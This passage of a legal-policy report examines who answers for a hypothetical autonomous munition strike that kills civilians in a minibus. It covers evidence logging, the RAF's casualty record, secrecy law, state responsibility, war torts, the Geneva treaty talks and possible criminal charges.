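British troops abroad usually remain under exclusive British criminal jurisdiction too, so the same reasoning would probably cover a British strike. This casts doubt on the Ministry's assumption that a host country's institutions would manage investigations on allied territory. The 2026 study also found that the Ministry has never tested that assumption. If the host cannot lawfully prosecute a British soldier, leaving the investigation to the host could itself breach Article 2.

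### What the munition must leave behind

In the minibus case, investigators can question the major and the operator, but software chose the target. To reconstruct that choice, they would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would help to settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data: camera images, position and time | What the munition saw, and whether it stayed inside its area | The Army, but only what the munition transmitted |
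| Model version, with the history of updates | Whether the nine-day-old update caused the mistake | The US firm and the maker |
| Settings: area, target type and attack threshold | What the major authorised | The Army, in the control station |
| Alerts, exactly as displayed | Whether the operator could have recognised a minibus | The Army, though perhaps only the maker can decode them |
| Operator inputs, including none | Whether the operator tried to abort | The Army, in the control station |
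| Communications: radio, messages and data link | Whether an abort order could have arrived | The Army and perhaps its ally |

Small errors or omissions could ruin this evidence. If the clocks in the munition and the control station differ by five seconds, nobody can tell whether the operator had 20 seconds or 15. An entry of "no input" is nearly useless on its own, because the operator may have studied the picture and accepted it, or may have been dealing with another alert. The log therefore has to record what was on the screen throughout.

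The contract largely decides whether investigators can get the suppliers' records. To search a British company's offices, service police would normally need the firm's cooperation or the help of a civilian police force. To compel the US firm, they would have to go through the American authorities. The Ministry can avoid most of that trouble by requiring suppliers to give it a copy of every model version it fields and the software needed to run it. Otherwise, the Army may have a complete record of what its soldiers did but hardly any record of what the machine did, which would make the soldiers look more culpable than they were.

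When a munition destroys itself, it also destroys the original images, the model's scores for vehicles it rejected, and anything it recorded after the data link failed. The unfired munitions still carry the same model, so investigators could run it on whatever video reached the ground. If the new version labelled the minibus as armour and the old version did not, the update would be the likely cause. If the new version did not label it as armour, that would prove less, because the compressed video differs from the images the munition processed.

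The munition's destruction is therefore a poor excuse for being unable to explain a strike. Before it dives, a munition could send a few still images, its confidence score and its model version. Jamming might block the message, and extra transmissions carry a military risk because the enemy can detect them. The Ministry should decide whether to require the message when it buys the weapon, and record its reasons.

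### One admitted death

Operation Shader, the British part of the campaign against Islamic State, began with air strikes in Iraq in 2014 and extended to Syria in 2015. By 2019, according to Forces News, the Ministry had reported more than 1,700 strikes, which it said had killed about 4,000 enemy fighters and one civilian.

The one admitted civilian death dates from 26 March 2018, when an RAF Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, fired a Hellfire missile at a vehicle in eastern Syria. Gavin Williamson, then Defence Secretary, said that a civilian motorbike had crossed into the strike area at the last moment. AFP's *Britain admits killing Syrian civilian in IS air strike* (2018) notes that his statement came a day after the BBC quoted a coalition source who believed that several RAF attacks had killed civilians.

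Even that admission is hard to confirm. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, investigated it with the Guardian in 2023 and found that the American-led coalition's casualty unit had reviewed the strike and concluded that it harmed no civilians. The Ministry had released RAF logs of strikes that killed militants, and they listed none on that day. Syrian groups that track civilian deaths had no record of it either. The Ministry may have had better information, but it has not released it.

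Other counts are much higher. Action on Armed Violence, a charity, concluded that nine RAF strikes between 2016 and 2018 had "likely or very likely" killed at least 29 civilians. The Ministry replied that there was "no evidence" of this, Forces News reported. Another investigation, by Airwars and the Guardian, found British links to strikes in which the coalition accepted 32 civilian deaths. For the whole coalition, the London Review of Books' *Benefit of the Doubt* compares an American admission of at least 1,437 deaths with Airwars' estimate of 8,000 to 13,000. The coalition figures include many strikes by other countries, so they do not show how many civilians the RAF killed.

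Much of the difference between the British and American figures probably comes from different standards of proof. The United States asks whether it is more likely than not that a strike harmed a civilian. According to the London Review of Books, the Ministry's witness could not state the British standard. Airwars calls it "exceptionally high", and critics have taken it to be close to the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt.

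Suppose that in each of 20 cases the evidence makes it 70% likely that a strike killed a civilian. Under the American test all 20 would count, and about six would be wrong. Under a 95% test none would count, although civilians had died in about 14. A high standard makes sense for convicting a pilot, but much less for deciding whether to tell a family what happened or for counting the dead.

The evidence was also weak, because the British could not visit strike sites in Syria and the coalition had a policy of not interviewing local people. Reviewers relied heavily on aerial images. Airwars quotes Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the RAF, as saying "you can't see through rubble". "No evidence" from such an inquiry means only that the cameras showed no sign of deaths, and the Ministry should not present it as a finding that nobody died.

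Many of the officials the consultant interviewed for the 2026 study thought the absence of credible allegations showed that their precautions worked. But the Ministry keeps no central register of allegations and does not systematically record why it dismisses them. Its experts compare each allegation with strike records and reject most, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating there. The study found the precautions rigorous, and they may well be as good as the officials believe, but the records needed to check this do not exist.

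The Ministry has since begun work on its investigation and response capabilities, and in April it was preparing advice to ministers. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026) welcomed the summary but noted that the full study would not be published. Airwars' *UK Military* page lists 11 incidents, some of them joint or only alleged British strikes. One is a British drone strike in Syria in June 2025 that reportedly killed up to two people.

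Unlike the RAF in these cases, the Army would have soldiers on the ground who could sometimes walk to the wreck, talk to witnesses and collect fragments with serial numbers. A Reaper can stay overhead and film the aftermath, but a loitering munition's camera is destroyed on impact, so the Army would need another drone to see the result. If a one-way drone landed far behind enemy lines, the Army would know as little as the RAF did in Syria.

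The same Ministry would handle the allegation, however, and its method of comparing allegations with strike records works badly for a weapon that identifies its own targets. The battlegroup's record would show an attack on an armoured vehicle, because the model labelled the minibus as one. An official checking a complaint about a minibus might find no matching strike and reject the complaint because of the model's mistake. To avoid this, officials must match allegations by time and place, and treat the munition's description of its target as unproven.

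### What the Ministry may keep secret

Sometimes the Ministry will neither confirm nor deny an event. Officials defend this by pointing out that if they denied every false allegation and stayed silent about the true ones, their silence would reveal which were true. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 similarly allows an authority, in some cases, to refuse to say whether it holds a requested document.

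More often the Ministry admits that it has information and relies on an exemption. Section 23, which covers information from or about the security agencies and special forces, is absolute. Sections 24 (national security), 26 (defence) and 27 (international relations) require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. When somebody asked about the March 2018 strike, the Ministry refused. The regulator, the ICO (2022), upheld the refusal under the defence and international relations exemptions, and let the Ministry withhold junior staff's names as personal data. A tribunal dismissed the appeal. Airwars reported in January 2026 that the tribunal in Airwars's own case against the Ministry had nonetheless found that the lack of published policies on civilian harm might "undermine public confidence".

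Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, had obtained quarterly figures on British air operations since 2015. The Ministry then withheld most of the figures for the last three months of 2022, and the dispute went to the First-tier Tribunal in *Cole v Information Commissioner* (2024). An RAF officer testified that strikes were now so rare that an enemy could more easily learn tactics from the numbers, especially by combining them with other information. Cole pointed out that the Ministry had no evidence of harm from its earlier disclosures.

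The tribunal sided with the Ministry. It heard part of the evidence in a closed session without Cole and gave him only a summary. The tribunal did not disclose in its public decision whether it relied on section 23 or section 24, because naming the exemption could show whether the security agencies or special forces were involved. Cole had also asked about reports of civilian casualties after a strike at Al Bab in Syria. The Ministry confirmed that an investigation had found none, but would not tell him whether the RAF had carried it out.

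The Army has good reason to keep some details secret, such as the munition's confidence threshold and the shapes that confuse its model, because an enemy could use them. But once the fighting had moved on, disclosing the date and place of a strike, and whether the munition was British, would give away very little. The Ministry's preference for ambiguity can extend beyond such technical details. Drone Wars' *Tribunal upholds MoD refusal to disclose details of UK Reaper drone missions* (2023) describes the organisation's request for a single total of missions outside Operation Shader and their general location. The Ministry argued that future missions depended partly on keeping their extent ambiguous.

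Requests sometimes produce documents. The Ministry first withheld its whole targeting policy, JSP 900, but released a redacted copy during the regulator's investigation, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2020). The Act covers public authorities, not private firms, so the families could not use it to request information from the munition's maker directly. They could, however, ask the Ministry for documents that the maker holds on its behalf.

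Closed hearings also take place in the ordinary courts. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge in a civil case can allow one side, usually the Government, to rely on sensitive material that the other side never sees. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests, but generally cannot discuss the material with that party after seeing it. The families could lose a claim without learning why. They also would not know to tell the special advocate that wedding guests had used a road shown on a secret map that day.

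The Government can lose a case even when much of the evidence is secret. Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms exports to Saudi Arabia for the war in Yemen, and the Court of Appeal heard the case partly in closed session. In 2019 it held that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not tried to decide whether past Saudi strikes had broken the law of armed conflict. The ruling concerned export licences and does not oblige the Army to investigate its own strikes, but it shows that judges can examine a failure to reach conclusions about past attacks.

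### When a court assumes that the computer worked

Suppose the service police charge the operator with negligence. The control station's log records a clear image on the screen for 20 seconds and no input. The operator says the screen showed only the words "armoured vehicle" and that the abort button did not respond.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been working properly. Once the presumption replaced that requirement, prosecutors no longer had to call an expert to vouch for records such as till receipts, but a defendant had to find some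 sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

The Post Office cases showed how hard it can be to challenge computer evidence. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and prosecutors charged the people who ran the branches with theft or false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900 wrongful convictions. The presumption that computers work correctly was only part of the reason. The Post Office and Horizon's supplier held the evidence of faults, and the Court of Appeal, which quashed 39 convictions in 2021, found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system.

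The operator would be in a similar position. The Army and the maker would hold the useful evidence, which would be the maker's list of known faults and other units' complaints about frozen screens. Prosecutors must disclose material that helps the defence, but they can only disclose what they have asked the maker for.

The presumption that a computer was working properly supports the claim that the control station recorded events correctly, but not the claim that the model identified the vehicle correctly. A model with a 2% false-alarm rate is working as designed when it occasionally mistakes a minibus for an armoured vehicle, so presuming that it was in good order gives a court no reason to believe its label. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that both the old section 69 and the present presumption were outdated.

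That submission answered a government call for evidence that ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. The Government does not appear to have published a response or changed the rule, so the operator's lawyers should assume the presumption still applies and ask for the fault records as early as possible.

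## When the United Kingdom answers as a state

If the country whose citizens died in the minibus complained to London, its complaint would be against the United Kingdom, and the major's name might never come up. Most of the rules for such complaints are in the International Law Commission's 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law that binds every state.

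Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The UK could therefore deny that the strike was British conduct, or admit that it was and deny that it broke any rule. Most excuses about machines are versions of the first defence, and they are weak. The second defence is much harder to answer.

### Whose conduct it was

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's conduct, and an organ can be a whole ministry or a single official of any rank. The armed forces are the clearest example. The major, the operator and the official who let the untested update through are all organs of the United Kingdom, so a foreign government doesn't need to establish which of them was most at fault.

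Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even if the organ exceeded its authority or ignored instructions, provided it was acting in its official capacity. If the Army had banned these munitions near main roads and the major had used them there, the ban would matter at the major's court martial but would not give the UK a defence against the other state.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied this reasoning in 2005 to Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It found Uganda responsible for their killing and looting, whether or not they had disobeyed orders. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

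Article 91 of Additional Protocol I applies the same idea to wars between states. A party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for all acts of people who form part of its armed forces. Some lawyers think that "all acts" includes crimes that soldiers commit off duty for private reasons, which the Commission's articles would normally exclude. That dispute doesn't affect the minibus case, because nobody involved was off duty. Article 91 requires compensation only for violations, so a state does not have to pay for every civilian it kills.

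### Weapon or agent

These rules attribute the conduct of people and institutions to the state, and none of them mentions machines. Nobody in the battlegroup chose the minibus, so one could argue that the choice was nobody's conduct and that the state therefore cannot answer for it.

Most writers on the subject reject this by treating the munition as a weapon like any other. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2023), Paola Gaeta argues that the people who deploy the weapon are the ones who act. On this view the major attacked when the battlegroup launched the munition, and its selection of the minibus was part of that attack, much as a shell's flight is part of an artillery attack. Bérénice Boutin's 2023 article on state responsibility for military AI also holds the state responsible through the conduct of the people who use the technology. She adds that a state can be responsible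 for failing to ensure, when developing or buying a system, that it complied with international law. In the invented case, that would cover the missing retest.

Magdalena Pacholska, writing the same year about AI and the principle of distinction, agrees that today's systems raise no special problem for state responsibility, because a commander still authorises their use. But she suggests treating a future weapon based on machine learning as an agent of the state, similar to a state organ, if it could change its own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance. She thinks it would be fairer to attribute such a weapon's conduct directly to the state that fielded it.

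Either way, the strike is British conduct. The disagreement matters more when someone has to judge a mistake. When a soldier misidentifies a target, lawyers commonly judge the mistake by what the soldier reasonably believed, but a recognition model has no beliefs. If the munition is an agent, a court would have to invent a standard for a reasonable munition or judge the UK by the result alone. If it is a weapon, the court can ask what the major believed at launch, what the operator saw during the 20 seconds, and what officials knew about the update.

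Treating the munition as a weapon seems right for the invented case. People at the US firm retrained its model, which did not change itself, and the deaths came at most half an hour after the launch. Pacholska's suggestion would be more useful for something like an armed sentry robot that adapted for a year after an officer switched it on. By then, the officer's belief on the first day would explain very little about why the robot fired.

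The British government's own position also makes it difficult for the UK to blame the machine. Its 2023 statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, *UK Intervention*, placed accountability for the use of these weapons on trained operators and on commanders at every level. The statement covers individuals and does not mention state liability. But operators and commanders are state organs, so if a decision to use these weapons is theirs, it is also the UK's.

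### When nobody was careless

Attribution establishes only that the UK acted. The Commission deliberately left a general requirement of fault out of its articles, so whether carelessness, knowledge or only a bad result is enough for a breach depends on the underlying rule. Some of the rules that matter after a strike require only reasonable care.

| Duty | What it requires | If the munition failed although nobody was careless |
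|---|---|---|
| Taking feasible precautions in attack | Reasonable care | No breach |
| Not making civilians the object of attack | Disputed: not aiming at civilians, or not hitting them by mistake either | A breach only on the stricter reading |
| Not striking the territory of a country outside the war | Mostly a result | Probably a breach, though the UK might have an excuse |
| Reviewing a new weapon | A review before use | No effect, because any breach happened earlier |

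It is disputed whether a state that hits civilians by mistake has made them "the object of attack". On one reading, the phrase implies a purpose, so a commander who reasonably believed that the target was a tank has broken no rule, and neither has the state. On the stricter reading, the UK attacked civilians because its munition dived on them, and the mistake matters only if someone is prosecuted. The text doesn't settle the question, and states rarely argue it in court. Pacholska traces the difficulty to this old uncertainty about mistakes and thinks AI adds little to it.

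A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia suggests how a tribunal might avoid the question. On 5 June 1998 Eritrean aircraft set out to bomb the airport at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, but on two sorties they bombed a residential area, killing dozens of civilians, including schoolchildren. The two countries' postwar claims commission did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It considered possible explanations for the error, including wrong targeting data in the aircraft's computers, but did not need to establish which was correct. In 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, partly because Eritrea had done little afterwards to investigate the error and prevent another.

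The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). SAS soldiers had shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. The judges accepted that the soldiers believed this honestly and with good reason. By ten votes to nine, they still found that the UK had breached the right to life, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. For example, the authorities had presented their suspicions to the soldiers as near certainties.

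These judgments weaken the defence that "the software failed". The UK could show that the munition worked normally until it misread the minibus, that the operator behaved reasonably, and that nobody wanted civilians to die. A tribunal could accept all of this and still ask why the Army launched a model that nobody had retested into an area with 90 civilian vehicles, and why nobody asked what the 2% false-alarm rate meant. The software's mistake doesn't excuse the earlier failure to take precautions.

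Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's *Mistakes in War* (2024) argues that a state can break the law through errors for which nobody could fairly be convicted. A single misidentified vehicle is weak evidence of a breach, but it would be very strong evidence if a munition misidentified minibuses in March, April and May and nobody changed its settings.

The excuse would succeed on other facts. Suppose the Army had tested the updated model on local vehicles and found a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The major had excluded the main road, and the operator had a live picture, but the minibus was carrying steel pipes on its roof and looked like a gun carrier from above. The strike would still have killed five civilians, but on the ordinary reading the UK would have broken no rule and would owe nothing under Article 91. The same is true today when an artillery shell with an undetectable flaw in its casing lands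 short and hits a farmhouse.

The foreign government would have to prove carelessness without access to the Army's logs. The ICJ has made some allowance for this since its first contested case, which the UK brought against Albania. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and the UK had no direct proof that it knew. The court ruled in 1949 that a state in the UK's position could rely more freely on inferences, because the other side had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay. A government that had lost five citizens could ask for the same treatment if the munition destroyed its own records and the Ministry had kept no copy of the model.

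### Jamming and hacking

The Army might say that the enemy interfered. The relevant rule is Article 23, on *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to keep its obligation. The Commission's standard example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into another country's airspace. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

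An army that launches drones at an enemy with jammers knows the drones may lose their signal. The battlegroup would have accepted that risk unless it had good reason to think the munition would behave safely when its data link failed, for example by flying into an empty field. If jamming only prevented the operator from aborting, the munition's model still misidentified the minibus, so Article 23 would not help the United Kingdom.

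Spoofing, in which the enemy feeds a drone a false position, is a somewhat better excuse. A munition whose navigation system places it over the valley may be ten kilometres away, above a town that the major never approved. But spoofing is also a familiar tactic, and a tribunal would want to know whether the munition could check its position by other means and what the Army had done to test this.

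If enemy hackers took full control and flew the munition into the minibus, their state would be responsible for the attack, because no British organ directed it. The UK would answer only for its own carelessness, such as leaving the control link unencrypted or continuing to launch after it learned of the intrusion. It would also need evidence of the takeover, since hacking is easy to claim when the weapon has destroyed itself. The unfired munitions and the control station's logs would therefore be important.

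Article 23, on *force majeure*, adds little to the duty of precautions. If the Army did everything feasible against interference, it did not breach that duty, and if it did less, it helped to cause the problem and cannot use the excuse. *Force majeure* matters mostly for duties that require a result. For example, if a hacked or spoofed munition crossed a border and hit a neutral country, the UK might have no other defence.

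### The ally's target data

Suppose the ally's intelligence staff had wrongly reported that the road was closed to civilians. The attack would still be British conduct because the British launched the munitions, and relying on the ally's report would be a defence only if doing so was reasonable. The major might reasonably accept an hour-old report from soldiers who could see the roadblock, but a week-old report would not be enough if a drone was available to check the road.

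The ally might also be responsible. Under Article 16, a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, and if the act would have been wrongful for the helper too. Carelessness is not enough. If the ally's officers knew that refugees had started using the road and sent the old report anyway, Article 16 could apply. If they had merely failed to update a database, it would not, though the ally might have broken its own duties if its staff helped to plan the attack.

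If the ally was honest but careless and the British reasonably trusted it, the passengers' state might have no good claim against the UK and a doubtful one against the ally. If both states have broken their duties, Article 47 lets the injured state claim against either, though it cannot recover more than its loss.

The roles will often be reversed, because ASGARD lets British sensors find targets for allies' weapons. If an ally strikes a minibus that British software had labelled as armour, the ally is the one that carried out the attack. The UK would be complicit if it knew how the ally was misusing the labels, for instance because its liaison officers had watched the ally strike several vehicles without any check. Boutin treats responsibility that derives from another state's conduct as a separate subject, and an army that shares a targeting network would be wise to do the same.

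The UK made a related denial in the case of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British soldiers detained in Basra for about three years from 2004. The government argued that the detention was attributable to the United Nations because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this in 2011 because the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over what the troops did. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had already reached a similar conclusion. Likewise, if a British major had approved the minibus strike, calling it an allied operation would not make it the ally's conduct.

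### The contractor at the controls

An engineer from the munition's maker might have had the abort button, perhaps because the battlegroup was short of trained operators. Much would depend on the engineer's status. Under the Reserve Forces Act 1996, some contractors' staff become "sponsored reserves", who do their usual work on operations as members of the armed forces. Article 4 would then cover the engineer like any other soldier.

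Article 5 covers people and companies whom the state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, but a civilian engineer's maintenance contract probably does not confer that authority. Article 8 is more likely to apply, because it attributes to the state the conduct of anyone who is in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a British captain were telling the engineer when to abort, attribution would be easy.

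Someone who ignores instructions is a harder case, because Article 7 covers organs and Article 5 bodies but not people whose conduct is attributed to the state only under Article 8. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives such people lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But a state that had effective control of the conduct remains responsible even if they disregarded a particular order. The ICJ set a demanding test of control in 1986, when it held that American money and training for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the rebels' abuses American conduct.

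Using contractors would not let the Ministry avoid responsibility for this strike, because the major still chose the area and the battlegroup still launched the strike. Putting an untrained or unsupervised civilian on the abort button would be evidence of poor precautions. Mistakes by the US firm's programmers would not normally be British conduct, because nobody in the Army directed how they retrained the model. However, the UK does answer for accepting their work without testing it.

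### Who can bring a claim

A state normally claims for harm to its own citizens, but it has no duty to do so. The passengers probably lived where the battle took place, which may well be the ally's territory. An ally that needs British troops would have a strong reason to accept a private apology instead of making a claim. If the passengers were citizens of the enemy state, their claim might be given up in a peace settlement. Where the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole, Article 48 lets other states demand that a violation stop and that the victims receive reparation, but states seldom do this for another state's citizens.

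A government willing to sue also needs a court with jurisdiction. The UK accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in many disputes, but not those with present or former Commonwealth members. The other state must also have accepted the court's jurisdiction. If the UK lost and refused to pay, the claimant could go to the UN Security Council, where the UK has a veto.

The UK has gone to court over what another state called an operator's mistake. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. In 2023 the UK joined Canada, Sweden and Ukraine in suing Iran at the ICJ, under a treaty on crimes against civil aviation that gives the court jurisdiction. They accused Iran of failing to take all practicable measures to prevent the shootdown and failing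 to investigate it properly. A British lawyer defending the minibus strike would have to explain why a misidentification should excuse the UK when the UK had not accepted that excuse from Iran.

Many cases end in payment without a finding of liability. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting responsibility.

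Additional Protocol I created a commission that can investigate alleged grave breaches and other serious violations, and the UK accepted its competence in 1999. The commission can act without special consent only if the complaining state has accepted it too. It cannot order anyone to pay, and it publishes its findings only if all the parties agree.

Families mostly have no claim of their own under these rules. In May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia, killing ten civilians. Relatives and survivors sued Germany, although German aircraft had not dropped the bombs. The German courts rejected the claim, and in 2013 the Constitutional Court confirmed that neither Article 91 nor its predecessor in the Hague Convention of 1907 entitles individuals to compensation. The Commission's Article 33 does not exclude individual rights that come from elsewhere, chiefly human rights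 treaties. The families may also be able to sue the Ministry in the English courts.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed closing the gap by making states pay whether or not anyone was at fault. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that these weapons could do things that looked like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. She compared this with the industrial revolution, when dangerous new machines led courts to develop the modern law of torts, which are civil wrongs usually remedied with money.

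Her early version covered serious violations of the law of armed conflict, so it depended on the same dispute about mistakes, because an accident that breaches no rule is not a violation, however bad its effects. Her 2022 article *War Torts* removed the problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful. Under that scheme, the families would be compensated even in the case of the minibus with pipes on its roof.

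Strict liability between states already exists for one dangerous technology. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. However, that case involved a single satellite that was not being used as a weapon.

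If liability applied only to autonomous weapons, it could push commanders towards weapons that do more harm. Shelling the valley might lawfully kill more civilians than the autonomous munitions would, but the state would owe compensation only for deaths caused by the munitions. Crootof's later version avoids this by covering all weapons, but it would be far more expensive, and states at war would be less likely to accept it.

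If states had to pay compensation, they would still have to obey the existing rules. At present they usually pay nothing for a lawful mistake, or whatever they choose to offer. Both points weaken another objection, that compensation would put a price on killing civilians, which a rich state could treat as an expense.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. The Ministry of Defence admitted only one civilian death from its strikes on Islamic State, when an admission carried little financial risk. If every admission meant an automatic payment, officials would have another reason to find "no evidence" of civilian deaths. Families would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the munition was British. War torts would need an independent body with access to strike records, and states may resist that more than the payments.

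### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing a more modest change, rules specifically for autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain. Its report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated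 with the weapon, while under the new wording the test is whether they operate together. He points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that make up the system could change from one strike to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review because it *could* feed data to one.

Applied to ASGARD, this could make a British drone, an ally's radar and an American model parts of a single weapon system, even if only for an afternoon. That would not change who launched the strike, but it would make it harder to establish which state was obliged to review which part. The hypothetical munition seems to fit the description, since it can complete an attack if the operator does nothing. In 2024 the UK objected to defining these weapons by what they could do, but two years later it did not block a criterion based on capability.

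The convention's five-yearly review conference had to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Six days later 163 countries voted in the General Assembly to support negotiations.

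CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that early on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, the conference president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reported that the expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form and that a binding protocol remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

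British policy has moved slowly in the same direction. In 2021 ministers were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The UK later joined the United States and four other countries in sponsoring draft articles that included measures on accountability, and in 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. But it did not join the 42 states, including France and Germany, that declared the draft elements ready for negotiation in September 2025, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36.

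The UK joined the November consensus, as Pollard told MPs. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* lists what the talks will consider, including how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. The UK only had to not object to join the consensus, so joining is compatible with the old British view that existing law is enough.

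None of this would help the minibus passengers, because a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it and would not normally apply to earlier strikes. Whatever its legal form, a new instrument is unlikely to change the rules on attribution, which don't need changing, but it could make breaches easier to prove. At present a foreign government has to argue that a reasonable commander would have demanded a retest or excluded the main road. If a binding protocol required states to retest every retrained model before use, that government would only have to show that the UK had not done so.

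## When a soldier, commander or programmer can be prosecuted

Even if the United Kingdom admitted that the minibus strike broke the law of armed conflict and paid the families, that would not convict anyone of a crime. To convict someone, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person committed a defined offence. Four charges are realistic after such a strike, and they differ mostly in how much fault they require.

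| Charge | Fault required | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | Intent and knowledge | Life if the killing would be murder, otherwise 30 years |
| Command responsibility for a subordinate's war crime | The commander knew or should have known | The same |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Exceptionally bad carelessness | Life |
| Negligent performance of a duty | Ordinary carelessness | Two years |

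The International Criminal Court Act 2001 covers war crimes committed in England and Wales, and war crimes committed abroad by British nationals, British residents and people under service jurisdiction. The Attorney General, a member of the Government, must consent to each prosecution under the 2001 Act. The Court Martial can try manslaughter under section 42 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, and section 15 of the same Act makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently.

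Parliament has to renew the 2006 Act every five years. The Act will lapse at the end of 2026 unless a new bill renews it, according to the UK government's memorandum on that bill, *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026). The two Houses were still exchanging amendments on 25 November, according to the UK Parliament's page *Armed Forces Bill* (2026).

### The operator who did nothing

The 2001 Act counts an omission as an act, so an operator could commit a war crime without touching the controls. The most relevant crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, which would fit an operator who recognised a minibus full of passengers and let the munition dive anyway.

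It would not fit an operator who believed the label "armoured vehicle". For crimes of intent, English courts ask what the defendant believed, so an honest mistake is a defence even if a more careful person would not have made it. An operator who was busy with another alert had no intention about the minibus.

Gross negligence manslaughter doesn't require intent. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time, and that the breach caused the death. They must also prove that the conduct was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. An operator who spent the 20 seconds playing a game on a phone might meet this test, but one who had two alerts at once and examined the wrong one first would not.

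The operator may also owe no duty of care, which gross negligence manslaughter requires. That duty comes from the civil law of negligence, so the operator's lawyers would cite combat immunity and argue that there can be no manslaughter where civil law recognises no duty. No British court appears to have decided this for a strike in combat.

The offence of negligent performance avoids that problem because the duty is a military one. The operator with the phone would probably be guilty. An operator who saw only a label and a score would be much harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to explain what a careful operator would have done with that display.

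Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, warned the House of Lords about such prosecutions. He argued in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that it would be unfair to blame someone who clearly could not understand the machine or intervene. He added that blaming such a "predesignated scapegoat" would leave the true source of the wrongdoing unaddressed.

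### What the major knew

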